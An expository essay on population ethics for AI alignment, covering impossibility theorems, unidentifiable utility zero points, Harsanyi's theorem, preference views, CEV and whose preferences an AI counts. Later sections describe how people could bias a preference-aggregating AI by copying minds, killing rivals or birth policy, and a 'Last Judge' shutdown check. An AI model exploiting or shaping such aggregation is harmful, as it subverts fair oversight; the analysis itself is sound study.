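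The argument works only if the same small increase in risk is acceptable however high the risk already is. If the acceptable increase shrank as the risk grew, the increases might never add up to certainty. Thornley, posting online as elliottthornley, discussed this point with someone who had proposed a modified lexical theory. He thought that the modified theory met only the weaker condition, which lets the acceptable increase depend on the existing risk. A defender of lexical theories could accept that condition and reject Thornley's, but would need to explain why an increase that is acceptable at low risk becomes unacceptable at high risk.

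### Choosing a condition to reject

If we keep transitivity and want to rank every pair of populations, we have to reject one of the conditions. Arrhenius calls Dominance Addition the weakest link in the simpler theorem. Someone might reject it because it allows great inequality, or because the added people deserve better lives than they get.

His favoured theorem, from *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), therefore uses a weaker condition called Weak Non-Sadism. It requires that, for some number of horrible lives, adding those lives is never better than adding people with lives worth living, however many such people are added. Critical-level rules with a level above zero violate even this condition, as the case of a thousand people at −100 showed.

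The same theorem replaces Quality with a condition meant to rule out the very repugnant conclusion. It requires that adding enough excellent lives be at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living. The total view violates this condition. Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof. Fixing it requires a slightly stronger version of the condition, which Thornley also considers compelling.

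Some theories are still worse than others, even though every theory violates some plausible condition. For example, a rule that ranks populations higher the worse off their members are would violate Egalitarian Dominance, and the fact that every rule violates something is no defense of it. We also can't choose a theory by counting the conditions it violates, because some conditions are much harder to give up than others. The theorems also leave many comparisons unaffected. For example, the total, average, critical-level and variable-value rules agree on how to rank Conserve and Deplete.

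Arrhenius concluded in 2000 that his theorem casts doubt on the whole project of finding a moral theory that fits our considered beliefs. Thornley is less pessimistic: despite the title of his paper, he wrote in the online exchange that a theory which implies the repugnant conclusion "can still be satisfactory". The theorems show that no theory can agree with every firm judgement people have about populations. A good theory might instead give us reason to change some of those judgements, but we would still have to decide which ones.

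## What preferences can and cannot say about people who may never exist

A designer can't avoid deciding between theories of population ethics just by leaving the ranking of Conserve, Deplete and Expand to people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises the usual method, which represents what each person wants by a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome. The system then maximises some combination of these functions. But the numbers it can infer from people's choices don't contain enough information to compare populations of different sizes.

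### A zero that choices don't reveal

The standard way to measure utility, developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses choices between lotteries. Suppose Nadia would rather spend a week in Rome than at home, and a week at home than in hospital. We assign Rome a utility of 100 and hospital 0. If she is indifferent between a week at home and a lottery with a 60% chance of Rome and a 40% chance of hospital, home gets 60. But our choice of 100 and 0 was arbitrary. If we had used 110 and 10, home would get 70, and we would predict exactly the same choices.

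Her choices therefore fix her utilities only up to scale and an added constant. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues (2022) show that a machine learning from someone's preferences will find many functions that fit equally well, even with unlimited data about which lotteries that person prefers. They add that the ambiguity is harmless if all these functions lead to the same decision.

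The constant has the same effect as a misjudged neutral level, so it matters only when the options differ in how many people exist. Adding k to everyone's utility raises the totals for Conserve and Deplete by 150k and the total for Expand by 350k.

| Policy | Total after adding k to everyone | k = 0 | k = −20 | k = −30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 10,500 + 150k | 10,500 | 7,500 | 6,000 |
| Deplete | 9,700 + 150k | 9,700 | 6,700 | 5,200 |
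| Expand | 16,000 + 350k | 16,000 | 9,000 | 5,500 |

Conserve and Expand tie when 10,500 + 150k = 16,000 + 350k, which gives k = −27.5. The system cannot learn from anyone's choices whether k is above or below −27.5.

Conserve and Expand tie at the same number under the critical-level rule, because adding −27.5 to everyone's utility is the same calculation as setting c to 27.5. A programmer who sets zero at a convenient point, such as the worst outcome in the training data, has therefore chosen a critical level, probably without knowing it.

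The average view doesn't depend on where zero is set, since adding k to everyone's utility raises every average by k. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) report in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* that if a rule may use only information that is unchanged by a common change of scale and zero, a few further conditions lead to the average view. If we also require that unaffected people never make a difference to the ranking, even when the populations differ in size, no rule satisfies all the conditions. But not knowing where zero lies is a poor reason to adopt the average view, because it doesn't make the view's odd implications about miserable lives easier to accept.

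Reward models, which AI companies use to train chatbots, have the same gap. A common type, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer a score and predicts people's choices from the difference between scores. If two answers score 3 and 1, the model predicts that people will prefer the first about 88% of the time, and it makes the same prediction for scores of 103 and 101. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that only the difference matters, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that any two sets of scores that fit such data exactly differ only by a constant added to every score.

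This causes trouble if a system fits a separate model to each person, as Russell proposes, and adds up the scores of whoever would exist. It causes none when a model chooses between two answers, or when people compare whole policies, because one constant then applies to every policy. People comparing Conserve with Expand must still bring their own view about population size.

Skalse and colleagues also describe data that would identify the zero point of the reward scale. Suppose a person can compare a stretch of behaviour with an empty stretch, in which nothing happens and the reward is zero by definition. If they prefer the behaviour about 73% of the time, the standard model gives it a score of 1, and adding any constant to that score would change the predicted percentage. This method depends on people's mistakes following the exact pattern that the model assumes.

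A whole life might similarly be compared with a life that contains no experiences. Blackorby and colleagues call a life neutral if it is exactly as good for the person living it as a life without experiences. They propose choosing a second reference point, an excellent life, and setting the neutral life at 0 and the excellent one at 1. If a neutral life is at 20 on someone's original scale and an excellent one is at 70, a life at 45 becomes 0.5. Rescaling everyone's utilities this way makes them comparable, provided that "excellent" means the same for each person.

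A robot can't learn Harriet's neutral level by watching which seat she takes on a plane, so somebody has to ask her or make an assumption. People not yet born can't be asked, so their neutral level has to be assumed. Knowing the neutral level also doesn't settle the critical level. Blackorby and colleagues recommend setting the critical level above neutral because they find the repugnant conclusion unacceptable, which is an ethical judgement rather than a measurement.

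### Harsanyi's theorem and its fixed list of people

Why add up utilities in the first place? The economist John Harsanyi gave the most influential answer in 1955. His aggregation theorem has three main assumptions:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.
- The social ranking of lotteries also follows expected utility.
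- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the two are equally good socially. This condition is called Pareto indifference.

It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) writes the result as w(x) = a<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub>(x) + … + a<sub>N</sub>u<sub>N</sub>(x) + b, where u<sub>i</sub>(x) is person i's utility in outcome x, a<sub>i</sub> is that person's weight, and b is a constant. The paper also proves that social utility stays close to a weighted sum when violations of the Pareto condition are small.

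An example with two people shows how powerful the assumptions are. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether Ines has a utility of 20 and Omar 0, or the reverse. In the other, both have 10 for certain. Each person's expected utility is 10 either way, so both are indifferent, and by Pareto indifference the lotteries are equally good. If it also makes no difference who is who, then 20 and 0 must be as good as 10 and 10, which means that only the total matters.

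The economists Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen rejected this result, objecting that a social ranking of this kind can't take account of fair procedures. It ranks tossing a coin for the 20 no higher than handing it to Ines.

For population ethics, the more important restriction is that the same N people must exist in every outcome. Across Conserve and Expand there are 400 people, but only 100 of them exist under both. Pareto indifference does not cover the other 300, because each of them has no utility in one of the two outcomes.

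*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2003) extends the theorem by adding an assumption to cover states in which a person doesn't exist. Suppose there are two equally likely states. Person 1 has 10 in the first and 20 in the second, while person 2 has 12 in the first and doesn't exist in the second. The paper assumes there is some fixed level c, at or above zero, such that adding person 2 to the second state at c wouldn't change how this prospect ranks against any other. Everyone then exists in every state, so Harsanyi's reasoning can start. The resulting rule subtracts c from each existing person's utility, adds up the results in each state, and ranks prospects by the expected total, here 21 − 1.5c. Neither the assumption nor the theorem gives the value of c.

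Later theorems rely on different assumptions and also leave the critical level, c, open. Spears and Zuber (2021), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, propose that it is better to give the higher chance of existing to the person who would have the better life. Suppose one possible person would live at 2 and another at 1, and we can give either of them a 50% chance of existing and the other 25%. Favouring the first gives an expected total of 1.25, against 1.0 for favouring the second. The expected number of people is 0.75 in both cases, so subtracting c for each person lowers both totals equally. A principle of this kind can therefore support adding up utilities but can't determine c. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) doesn't assume expected utility theory and still reaches a family of rules that includes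 the total view.

*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2016) includes non-existence among the things that can happen to an individual, so that a single ranking covers good lives, bad lives and no life at all. The social ranking then follows from the individual one. Depending on how we treat the value of existence, the result can be a critical-level rule or a form of the average view. This approach at least makes clear that we would need to know how a life compares with no life for the person concerned.

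### Three ways to count a new preference

If a person's welfare consists in getting what they want, creating a person raises a question about the new preferences that come with them. We have to decide whether satisfying those preferences adds something good or only removes a problem we caused.

Suppose that everyone has 100 equally strong preferences, and that each person's score in the three-policy example is the number of their preferences that are satisfied. Someone at 70 then has 70 satisfied preferences and 30 frustrated ones.

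| What counts | Conserve | Deplete | Expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied preferences | 10,500 | 9,700 | 16,000 |
| Satisfied minus frustrated | 6,000 | 4,400 | −3,000 |
| Frustrated preferences, as a loss | −4,500 | −5,300 | −19,000 |
| Satisfied preferences of existing people | 7,000 | 7,200 | 6,000 |

The first two rows are versions of the total preference view, on which creating a preference and satisfying it makes the world better. They differ on Expand because the second also subtracts frustrations, so adding a person is an improvement only if more than 50 of their preferences are satisfied. In the third row, adding even a person with 99 satisfied preferences counts as a slight loss. The three rows again amount to critical levels, at 0, 50 and 100 satisfied preferences.

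The third row represents antifrustrationism, which the philosopher Christoph Fehige defended in 1998. Fehige thought that if we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red, we have done her no good. On his view, what matters is that people have no frustrated preferences, and someone who never had a preference is no worse off in that respect than someone who had it satisfied. In a passage that Knutsson (2024) quotes, Fehige compares a person whose preferences are all satisfied to a barrel full to the rim. Taking out a glass of water makes the barrel slightly less full, but nothing could make it more than full.

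Peter Singer once suggested a similar model in *Practical Ethics*. In his model, creating a preference enters a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying the preference only cancels the debit. He has since defended the total view.

Antifrustrationism implies that it would be better for the community to stop having children, if it could do so and keep its existing members at 72, because only 2,800 preferences would then be frustrated, fewer than under any of the three policies. Fehige accepted that "nothing can be better than an empty world". Knutsson agrees that the best population size is zero, and also denies that positive welfare exists. He thinks Arrhenius's impossibility theorems do not threaten his position, since most of them assume that gains to happy people can make up for someone else's misery, which he rejects. The philosopher Timothy Sprigge, by contrast, saw nothing odd in 1968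 about favouring more people so long as they would enjoy life.

Knutsson thinks that such disagreements come down mostly to different basic judgements, and the barrel seems to support this. The barrel illustrates the view well, but it will persuade only those who already think of a good life as one with nothing missing. Kate's case is a better argument, because the pill does seem not to benefit her. But a desire to see a tree painted red is unconnected to anything else in her life. If she instead came to love music and often heard it played well, many people would say that her life had improved, although she had no such preference before.

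The last row applies necessitarianism to preferences, counting only those that people hold whichever option we choose. This view doesn't imply that an empty world is best. But like necessitarianism about welfare, it implies that we should choose Deplete no matter how badly the new people fare.

### A person made to want very little

An AI system that can influence who exists may also influence what those people want, by affecting which embryos parents choose or how children grow up. Suppose it could bring about the birth of Ada, who would want only ten things, all cheap to supply, including plain food, a warm room and a regular routine. A typical new resident under Conserve would have 70 satisfied preferences and 30 frustrated ones.

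If the system counts satisfied preferences, Ada contributes 10 and the typical resident 70, so eight Adas score higher than one typical resident. If each Ada also needs only a twentieth of the resources, the system should fill the land with Adas. If it instead scores people by the share of their preferences that it satisfies, even a single Ada outscores the typical resident, by 100% to 70%. In both cases the system has read everyone's preferences correctly, because Ada really does want a warm room and gets one.

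Antifrustrationism removes the incentive to create Adas in large numbers, since creating each one is only neutral. But it increases the incentive to create them in place of other people. Replacing the 50 new residents under Conserve with 50 Adas would prevent 1,500 frustrations, so the view favours the Adas whenever the community is going to have children anyway.

Counting only independent preferences gives the system no reason to create Ada for her own sake, and no reason to replace anyone with her. But it also gives the system no reason to avoid creating Ben, who will want a hundred things and get none of them. Once Ben exists, his preferences count, so the system would then have strong reason to relieve frustrations it had no reason to prevent.

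It is hard to describe what seems to be missing from Ada's life using preferences alone. Blackorby and colleagues use a broader idea of well-being, which includes understanding, autonomy, accomplishment and good relationships. By that standard, Ada's life may be poor even though she would not change it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a ranking of options leaves out why someone wants what they want. They would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people concerned could agree on. A planning system, for example, might have a standard against shaping people's desires to make its own task easier. This would deal with Ada's case better than any of the three ways of counting preferences, but only because it no longer treats preferences as decisive. Ada also could not take part in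 agreeing on the standard.

### Preferring to exist

Many people are glad to have been born. If we could treat this as a preference for existing over never existing, it might give us the missing zero point, since a life would be at zero when the person living it was indifferent between the two.

Broome argues that existing can't be better for anyone than never existing. If it were better for Mary to exist, it would have been worse for her never to have existed. But if she had never existed, there would have been no Mary for it to be worse for. Krister Bykvist also rejects the comparison. Both can still accept McMahan's point that Mary's life may be good for her.

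Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply by imagining a guardian angel who cares only about Mary. On their account, an outcome is better for Mary if the angel ought to prefer it for her sake. If Mary exists and has a good life, the angel ought to prefer that she exists. If she had never existed, the angel would have had nobody to care about. They therefore accept that existing can be better for Mary but deny the next step in Broome's argument, that never existing would have been worse for her.

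If existing is better for Mary than never existing, it is better in an odd sense, because we expect the worse option to be worse whichever one happens. The comparison involves Mary and two outcomes, and Mary is missing from one of them. A defender can answer that if Mary exists, all three are available to compare, even though one outcome is merely possible. But the angel's preference probably adds nothing to the claim that Mary's life is good for her, which Broome can accept.

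Others go further than Arrhenius and Rabinowicz. In *On the social and personal value of existence*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2014) argue that existing can be better for a person than never existing, and that never existing can be worse for them. *The Worseness of Nonexistence* lists the philosophers R. M. Hare and Melinda Roberts among earlier defenders of such comparisons. In *Comparing existence and non-existence*, Greaves and Cusbert (2021) suggest that "better for Mary" relates two ways things could go for her, without Mary herself being one of the things related. If so, her absence from one outcome doesn't by itself make the comparison impossible. Their account leaves open whether existing is better for anyone than never existing.

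A system that learns preferences faces a different difficulty even if Broome is wrong. Mary can prefer a world with her in it, just as a parent can prefer that their children do well after the parent's death, but only people who exist can report such preferences. The system would therefore have the same problem as actualism, since the new people might all be glad of whichever policy the community chose.

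The method of lotteries doesn't help much either. To measure how strongly Mary prefers existing, we would have to ask what risk of never existing she would accept for a better life. Nobody has ever faced such a choice. Mary can imagine it, but her answer may reflect her fear of death more than any view about never having existed.

### Relying on existing people's concern

If possible people can't tell a system what they want, perhaps existing people can speak for them. Most people care about what happens after they die, and Russell's broad definition of preference includes that concern. A system could then consult only existing people and still protect later ones.

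In the three-policy example, a little concern for the next generation is enough to change the result. Compared with Deplete, Conserve leaves each existing person 2 points worse off and raises the next generation's average welfare by 20 points. Existing people will therefore prefer Conserve if they give a point of that average more than a tenth of the weight they give a point of their own welfare. They will also prefer Conserve to Expand, which is worse both for them and for the next generation's average.

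But they might care about the next generation's total welfare instead, which is 3,500 under Conserve, 2,500 under Deplete and 10,000 under Expand. If they count each of those points a thousandth as much as one of their own, Deplete comes first with 74.5, followed by Conserve with 73.5 and Expand with 70. If they count each point two-thousandths as much, Expand comes first with 80, and the other two tie at 77. No weight puts Conserve first. So the system's advice depends on whether existing people care about average or total welfare, and people who care about the total also need to know what level of welfare counts as zero.

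This protection also lasts only as long as existing people care about future people. They may care a lot about their own grandchildren and little about anyone else's, or not at all about people two centuries away. If 100 existing people lost interest in the future, the system would go back to recommending Deplete, although nothing would have changed for the people who come later.

A designer could try to guard against this by also counting later people's own welfare, but that would count the same benefits twice. If each of the 100 existing people gives a new person's welfare a weight of 0.002, each point of that welfare adds 1 directly and 0.2 more through their concern. The more existing people cared about a new person, the more that person's welfare would count. Blackorby and colleagues separate a person's well-being from their actual preferences partly because altruism can make the two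 diverge. Leaving out altruism avoids the double counting, but the system then needs a zero point for new people's welfare, which nobody's choices supplied.

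## Whose preferences an AI should count, and how that group can be manipulated

A system that follows people's preferences has to start with some group of people. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, studied proposals for AI systems to act on the combined values of society. He pointed out that anyone who builds such a system has to make three decisions:

- Standing: whose values does the system count?
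- Measurement: how does it find out what each of them values?
- Aggregation: how does it combine their values into one ranking of options?

Each decision can change what the system does. On measurement, Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh future gains and losses against present ones. The discount rates ranged from −6%, at which later gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which they count for nothing. Much of the variation seems to come from the researchers' methods. On aggregation, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 people rank three options, and three well-known voting rules each put a different option first.

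Chatbots mostly learn from annotators who compare pairs of answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method as learning from a "target population of annotators". Developers hope the result will suit a wider population of users, but only the annotators have standing.

Baum argues that an AI cannot work out for itself who should count, because any procedure for revising a group's membership must already have members. Women in the United States and elsewhere got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Similarly, a system that asks people whether future generations should count must first decide whom to ask, and if it asks only existing people, they will decide for everyone else.

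Baum concludes that designers can't avoid moral choices by deferring to society. He adds that deciding who counts may matter more than choosing between following preferences and promoting welfare, because either kind of system might act in much the same way once its designers have decided whether to count future generations.

### Counting votes on the three policies

Suppose everyone with standing votes for one of the three policies. The 100 existing people vote for Deplete, the best policy for them. Assume new people vote for whichever policy creates them. They would all have lives worth living, and we can suppose they would be glad to be alive, though philosophers dispute whether anyone can prefer existing to never existing.

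| Who votes | Conserve | Deplete | Expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Everyone who would live under Conserve | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Everyone who would live under Deplete | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Everyone who would live under Expand | 0 | 100 | 250 |
| All possible people | 50 | 150 | 250 |

Existing people vote unanimously for Deplete, but among all possible people, Expand wins with 250 of 450 votes. If we instead count only the votes of the people who would live under each policy, Deplete wins by 150 to 0 and Expand by 250 to 100, so most of the community would approve of either policy if it were adopted. Conserve loses by 50 to 100.

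Conserve does so badly partly because a vote doesn't measure how much people care. Each existing person would lose only 2 points by accepting Conserve instead of Deplete. If we weighted votes by welfare, and assigned zero to people under policies that never create them, the totals for all possible people would match those of the total view. Conserve would then beat Deplete but still lose to Expand.

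The results also depend on the assumption that new people have a preference between existing and never existing. If they had none, they would abstain, and Deplete would win in every row on the votes of the 100 existing people.

### The case for counting existing people

The best-known proposal that gives standing to existing people is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that an advanced AI should do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. The system would start from the people alive today, whose extrapolated wishes could then add others, such as chimpanzees, to the group. Russell's proposal also starts with existing people, though he regards population size as an open question.

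Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page on the proposal, defends this starting point with three arguments. It considers whether to include all mammals from the outset:

1. If we ought to include them, the extrapolated humans will realise this and can add them. If including them is a mistake, building it in from the start may make it permanent.
2. Animals' extrapolated wishes might be horrifying, even if we ought to care about their welfare.
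3. Living humans are the ones who can support the project, tolerate it or fight over it, and "everyone now alive" is an obvious group for them to agree on.

Arbital acknowledges that the people building the AI could also use the first two arguments to justify consulting only themselves, on the grounds that they can add everyone else later if that turns out to be right. So the case for consulting living humans rests mainly on the third argument, that they form a workable coalition.

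Avoiding a fight over the first very powerful AI is a good reason to count the living, because such a fight could be disastrous. But it doesn't show that later people's wishes matter less. People who don't exist yet can't withdraw their support from a project, but neither can infants or tribes that have never heard of AI, and Arbital's proposal includes both. It does so partly because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes, which is also true of a child born next year.

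A coalition might also not settle on one vote for each living person. A commenter on the Arbital page imagines rich people proposing to weight votes by current influence, traditionalists wanting to include everyone who has ever lived, and parents of many children asking for votes for future generations. The commenter adds that if the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural bargain gives each party just enough influence to keep it from defecting. Equal votes would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator. This seems a serious problem for the coalition argument, because the argument favours the powerful over the weak for the same reason it favours the living over the unborn.

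Defenders of CEV can answer that a system which counts only living people's preferences would still protect later generations if those people would, on reflection, want it to. A minority might be enough, since Yudkowsky would let a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity outweigh a slight, confused one held by 60%. Arbital makes this point about vegans, who could expect CEV to protect animals because few other people would gain much from hurting them.

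The answer is weaker when the majority has something to gain, as existing people do from Deplete. For this reason, Eckersley warned that pooling living people's preferences may produce a dictatorship of the present. Yudkowsky himself describes a much worse case, in which most people turn out to be selfish even after reflection. They might then vote for a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them. The rule would not disadvantage any voter, because its victims would not exist until after the vote.

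He considers a safeguard called the Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or shut the system down. Arbital proposes a more elaborate check, in which the result can be rejected based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. The system would then try again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if given unchecked power. Both safeguards protect future people only if the people carrying out the check care about them.

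Reflection may not lead people to value future generations either. Baum cites the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that creating people can harm them but can never benefit them, and that humanity should therefore die out. Benatar presumably came to want this only after thinking hard about it. If extrapolation led most people to his view, a system following CEV would favour extinction. Baum thinks this would be worse than following people's unreflective wishes, though Benatar would call it moral progress. Baum says that whether such cases are rare is an empirical question that may not have an answer yet.

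### Counting the people a choice would produce

A natural alternative is to give a vote to everyone who will live with the result. This fits the common belief that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, which political philosophers call the all-affected principle. Voting this way would count the 50 people born under Deplete as well as the 100 who chose it.

But we can't identify the people who will live with the result until we know which policy the system will choose. Deplete and Expand would each win among the people that policy would produce, so a system following this rule could justify either. The rule is circular in the same way as actualism.

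We could try to break the tie by comparing each policy's approval among its own people. Deplete has 100% approval, Expand 71% and Conserve 33%, so Deplete wins on percentages. Expand wins on number of supporters, with 250 against 150 for Deplete and 50 for Conserve. Choosing between these tie-breakers raises the same issue as choosing between average and total welfare.

Giving standing to all possible people removes the circularity, because the same 450 people count whatever the community does. Its fairness also has some appeal, since nobody loses their vote merely because someone else decided they should not be born.

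The drawback is that voting by all possible people favors policies that create more people, even if those people live much less well. Every policy gets one vote from each person it would create, as long as that person's life would be worth living. Suppose a fourth policy gave existing people 60 points each, as Expand does, and created 251 new people with 1 point each. It would beat Expand by one vote, even though Expand's 250 new people would have 40 points each. The total view at least ranks Expand far higher, because its ranking depends on how well people live.

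This example also shows that whoever draws up the list of policies can change the electorate. Adding the fourth policy increased the number of possible people from 450 to 701. A system that considered every feasible policy would have to consult an astronomical number of people, nearly all of whom will never exist.

### Appointing trustees for later people

The remaining approach is to give existing people their own votes and appoint trustees to represent those who come later. Baum compares this to an absent voter letting a trusted associate vote on their behalf, and notes that some proposals for representing future generations in today's democracies work similarly. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives may be needed for anyone whose preferences we can't easily ask about. Their examples are small children and animals, but the same reasoning applies to people who haven't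 been born.

A trustee could object to Deplete before it is too late. The trustee would not need to claim that Deplete will harm any particular person, because their job would be to act for whoever lives in the community later.

It is hard to say how many votes a trustee should have. With 50 votes for Conserve, the trustee would lose to the 100 existing people. With more than 100, it could outvote them on everything. One vote for each later person doesn't give a definite number, because there will be 50 such people under Conserve or Deplete and 250 under Expand. Baum notes that the Earth should remain habitable for a few billion years, so trustees with votes in proportion to the future population could overrule the living on every question.

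A limited veto would avoid this. The trustee could block any policy that would leave later people below some minimum level. With a minimum of 60, the trustee would block both Deplete and Expand, because later people have 50 under Deplete and 40 under Expand, and only Conserve would remain. With a minimum of 45, the trustee would block only Expand, and existing people would then choose Deplete. The outcome depends on the minimum, which somebody would have to set.

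The trustee would also need a theory of population ethics. To advise on Conserve and Expand, for example, they would have to judge whether 50 people at 70 are better than 250 people at 40. Still, trustees seem to deserve more attention than the other three approaches, because a trustee with a veto can protect later people without anyone having to decide how many of them get to vote. People could also criticize the trustee's theory, whereas they might never discuss a theory hidden in the choice of voters. The main practical danger is that existing people would appoint the trustees and might pick ones who rarely object.

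### Values that nobody holds yet

Trustees have to guess what later people will value. As Baum points out, we can't survey people who don't exist, watch how they behave or scan their brains. An AI system might make better guesses than we can, but it would have no direct evidence to check them against.

Later people's values depend partly on what the AI does, so better forecasting would not solve the whole problem. Children who grow up on protected land under Conserve might love wilderness, while children who grow up under Expand might love crowded towns and large families. Even if the system predicted both correctly, the predictions would not show which values it should follow. If it chose a policy and then asked the next generation about it, people might approve of whichever policy had shaped them.

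Baum gives a more extreme example. Suppose an AI that controls the world follows CEV, and humans would, on reflection, prefer to remain human rather than become technologically enhanced "posthumans". If only humans have standing, posthumans may never exist. If posthumans have standing too, the system has to balance their wish to exist against the humans' wish to stay as they are. The designers' decision in advance about whether to count posthumans could therefore determine whether any ever exist.

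Yudkowsky noticed a related problem in his own proposal, CEV. The system is supposed to predict what people will come to value, but its decisions will be among the main influences on the future it is predicting. He wrote that he was still considering how to order the steps to avoid an infinite regress.

He also discussed the possibility that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would itself be a person. If so, a system that consulted possible people by simulating them would bring some of them into existence to ask whether they should exist. Cruder models would avoid this, but they might be systematically biased or less accurate.

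### A man who copies himself

If a system gives everyone in a group an equal say, people can gain influence by changing who is in the group. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, illustrated this in 2010 with a story about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which gives every human equal weight. A research institute is a week away from running CEV, and its rival, Dr. Evil, cannot build a competing AI in time. He decides instead to scan his brain into software and make a trillion copies of himself, which would leave the rest of humanity with less than 1% of the weight.

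He has room for only a few hundred complete copies, but a trillion nearly identical files compress to little more than the size of one. He gives each copy a slightly different experience in case the system counts exact duplicates as one person.

Giving less weight to minds that resemble each other would make it harder to gain influence by copying minds. But people who share a culture or religion also resemble each other, so this would reduce the influence of ordinary majorities and increase that of eccentrics. Weighting people by how much experience they have had, or how much computation their minds will use, would make dormant copies less useful, but would still favour anyone who could afford to run many copies.

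We could instead argue that compressed copies are only potential people, and that the rest of us have even more potential copies than Dr. Evil has stored. This would give standing to all possible humans. Wei Dai replied that we would then need a definition of "human" that applies to minds that have never existed. If the designers chose a typical mind and counted every mind close enough to it, they could get whatever result they liked by choosing a different typical mind. If they used the average of all existing minds, Dr. Evil's copies would shift the average.

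Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into group decisions, call a voting rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part several times under different accounts. A rule that protects against lying may still lack this property. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the system takes the average, the first person can lower it from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. If it takes the median, which is 6, reporting 0 makes no difference. But adding two copies of the first person would make the ratings 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median would fall to 3 without anyone lying.

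Checking for false names may not help against copies. An online troll with three accounts is one person, but if Dr. Evil's copies were awake and had started to lead separate lives, they might be a trillion people. Some would say that their preferences would then matter a great deal, and that the wrong was in creating them. Baum raises the same difficulty about AI systems with standing, which would be easy to copy in huge numbers. He says that denying them a vote because they would outnumber us would resemble apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority. But if they could vote, they could gain control of the whole process.

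Wei Dai had come to suspect that preference utilitarianism, the idea of adding up everyone's preferences, was itself mistaken, and he offered the story as further evidence. The story seems to be strong evidence against giving equal weight to the preferences of everyone who exists when the system is switched on. It is weaker evidence against a system with some independent way to judge how the group came to have its members.

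### Killing, birth policy and other methods

Copying requires technology that Dr. Evil had and we don't, but other methods are much older. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, classified the ways in which someone could bias a system that follows society's values. He separated manipulation of a system's design from manipulation of the world in which it operates, and gave an example of each kind:

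| Decision | Manipulating the design | Manipulating the world |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None listed |

If an AI system follows the values of everyone currently alive, people can manipulate it by killing their rivals. Baum imagines two countries, one investing in AI and the other in weapons. The first builds a very powerful AI and, with good intentions, designs it to serve all living humans. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the AI goes on to serve the killers. Baum thinks laws against murder and the scale of killing required make this unlikely in ordinary circumstances. But if an AI were about to shape the whole future, the stakes might be high enough to tempt a state, and a state might also misjudge the consequences of an attack.

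Birth policy can change the group more slowly. Baum cites a study of fertility policy in Israel, which he describes as aimed partly at maintaining a Jewish majority. He also cites the forced sterilisation of particular groups in many countries. These policies had nothing to do with AI, but they show that governments already try to influence who will make up the population. A government that expected an AI system to count the preferences of everyone alive in thirty years would have another reason to do so.

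We need a standard to tell these acts apart from legitimate influence, because teaching ethics also changes what people value, and encouraging people to vote also changes who takes part. Baum suggests three possible tests: whether an existing collective decision, such as a democratic law, permits the act; whether the act improves the choice of standing, measurement or aggregation; and whether it is good according to a separate ethical theory. Killing can pass the second test, because if standing belongs to all living adults, the dead have none and the system still counts everyone it should. In a dictatorship whose laws did not come from any collective decision, the first test may not rule out killing either. Only a separate ethical theory would then rule it out, and Baum takes this as a reason not to rely entirely on society's combined values.

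### Fixing the group at a past date

One way to remove these incentives is to count only the people who were alive on some past date. Nobody can now change who was alive on 1 January 2000, so no one could gain votes by copying themselves or raising the birth rate. A fixed date would also give the system a definite group to consult, instead of one that changes with every birth and death.

Wei Dai considered this proposal and asked why it would be fair. Counting the people alive in 2000 gives more weight to groups that grew quickly between 1900 and 2000, and choosing any earlier date, such as 1900, favors groups that grew quickly before then. He asked why Dr. Evil's increase in numbers was less legitimate than all the earlier ones.

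Colonialism gives the objection a real historical case. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of the world's population, perhaps a large majority in the Americas, if they had not suffered genocide. This share is hard to estimate exactly, because imported diseases might have killed many people even if the settlers had meant no harm. He also says that Indigenous peoples tend to give more weight to nonhuman life and future generations. If so, a system that counted the preferences of everyone alive in 2000 would give less weight to future people because of past killings. Baum says that ignoring this history amounts to accepting that might makes right.

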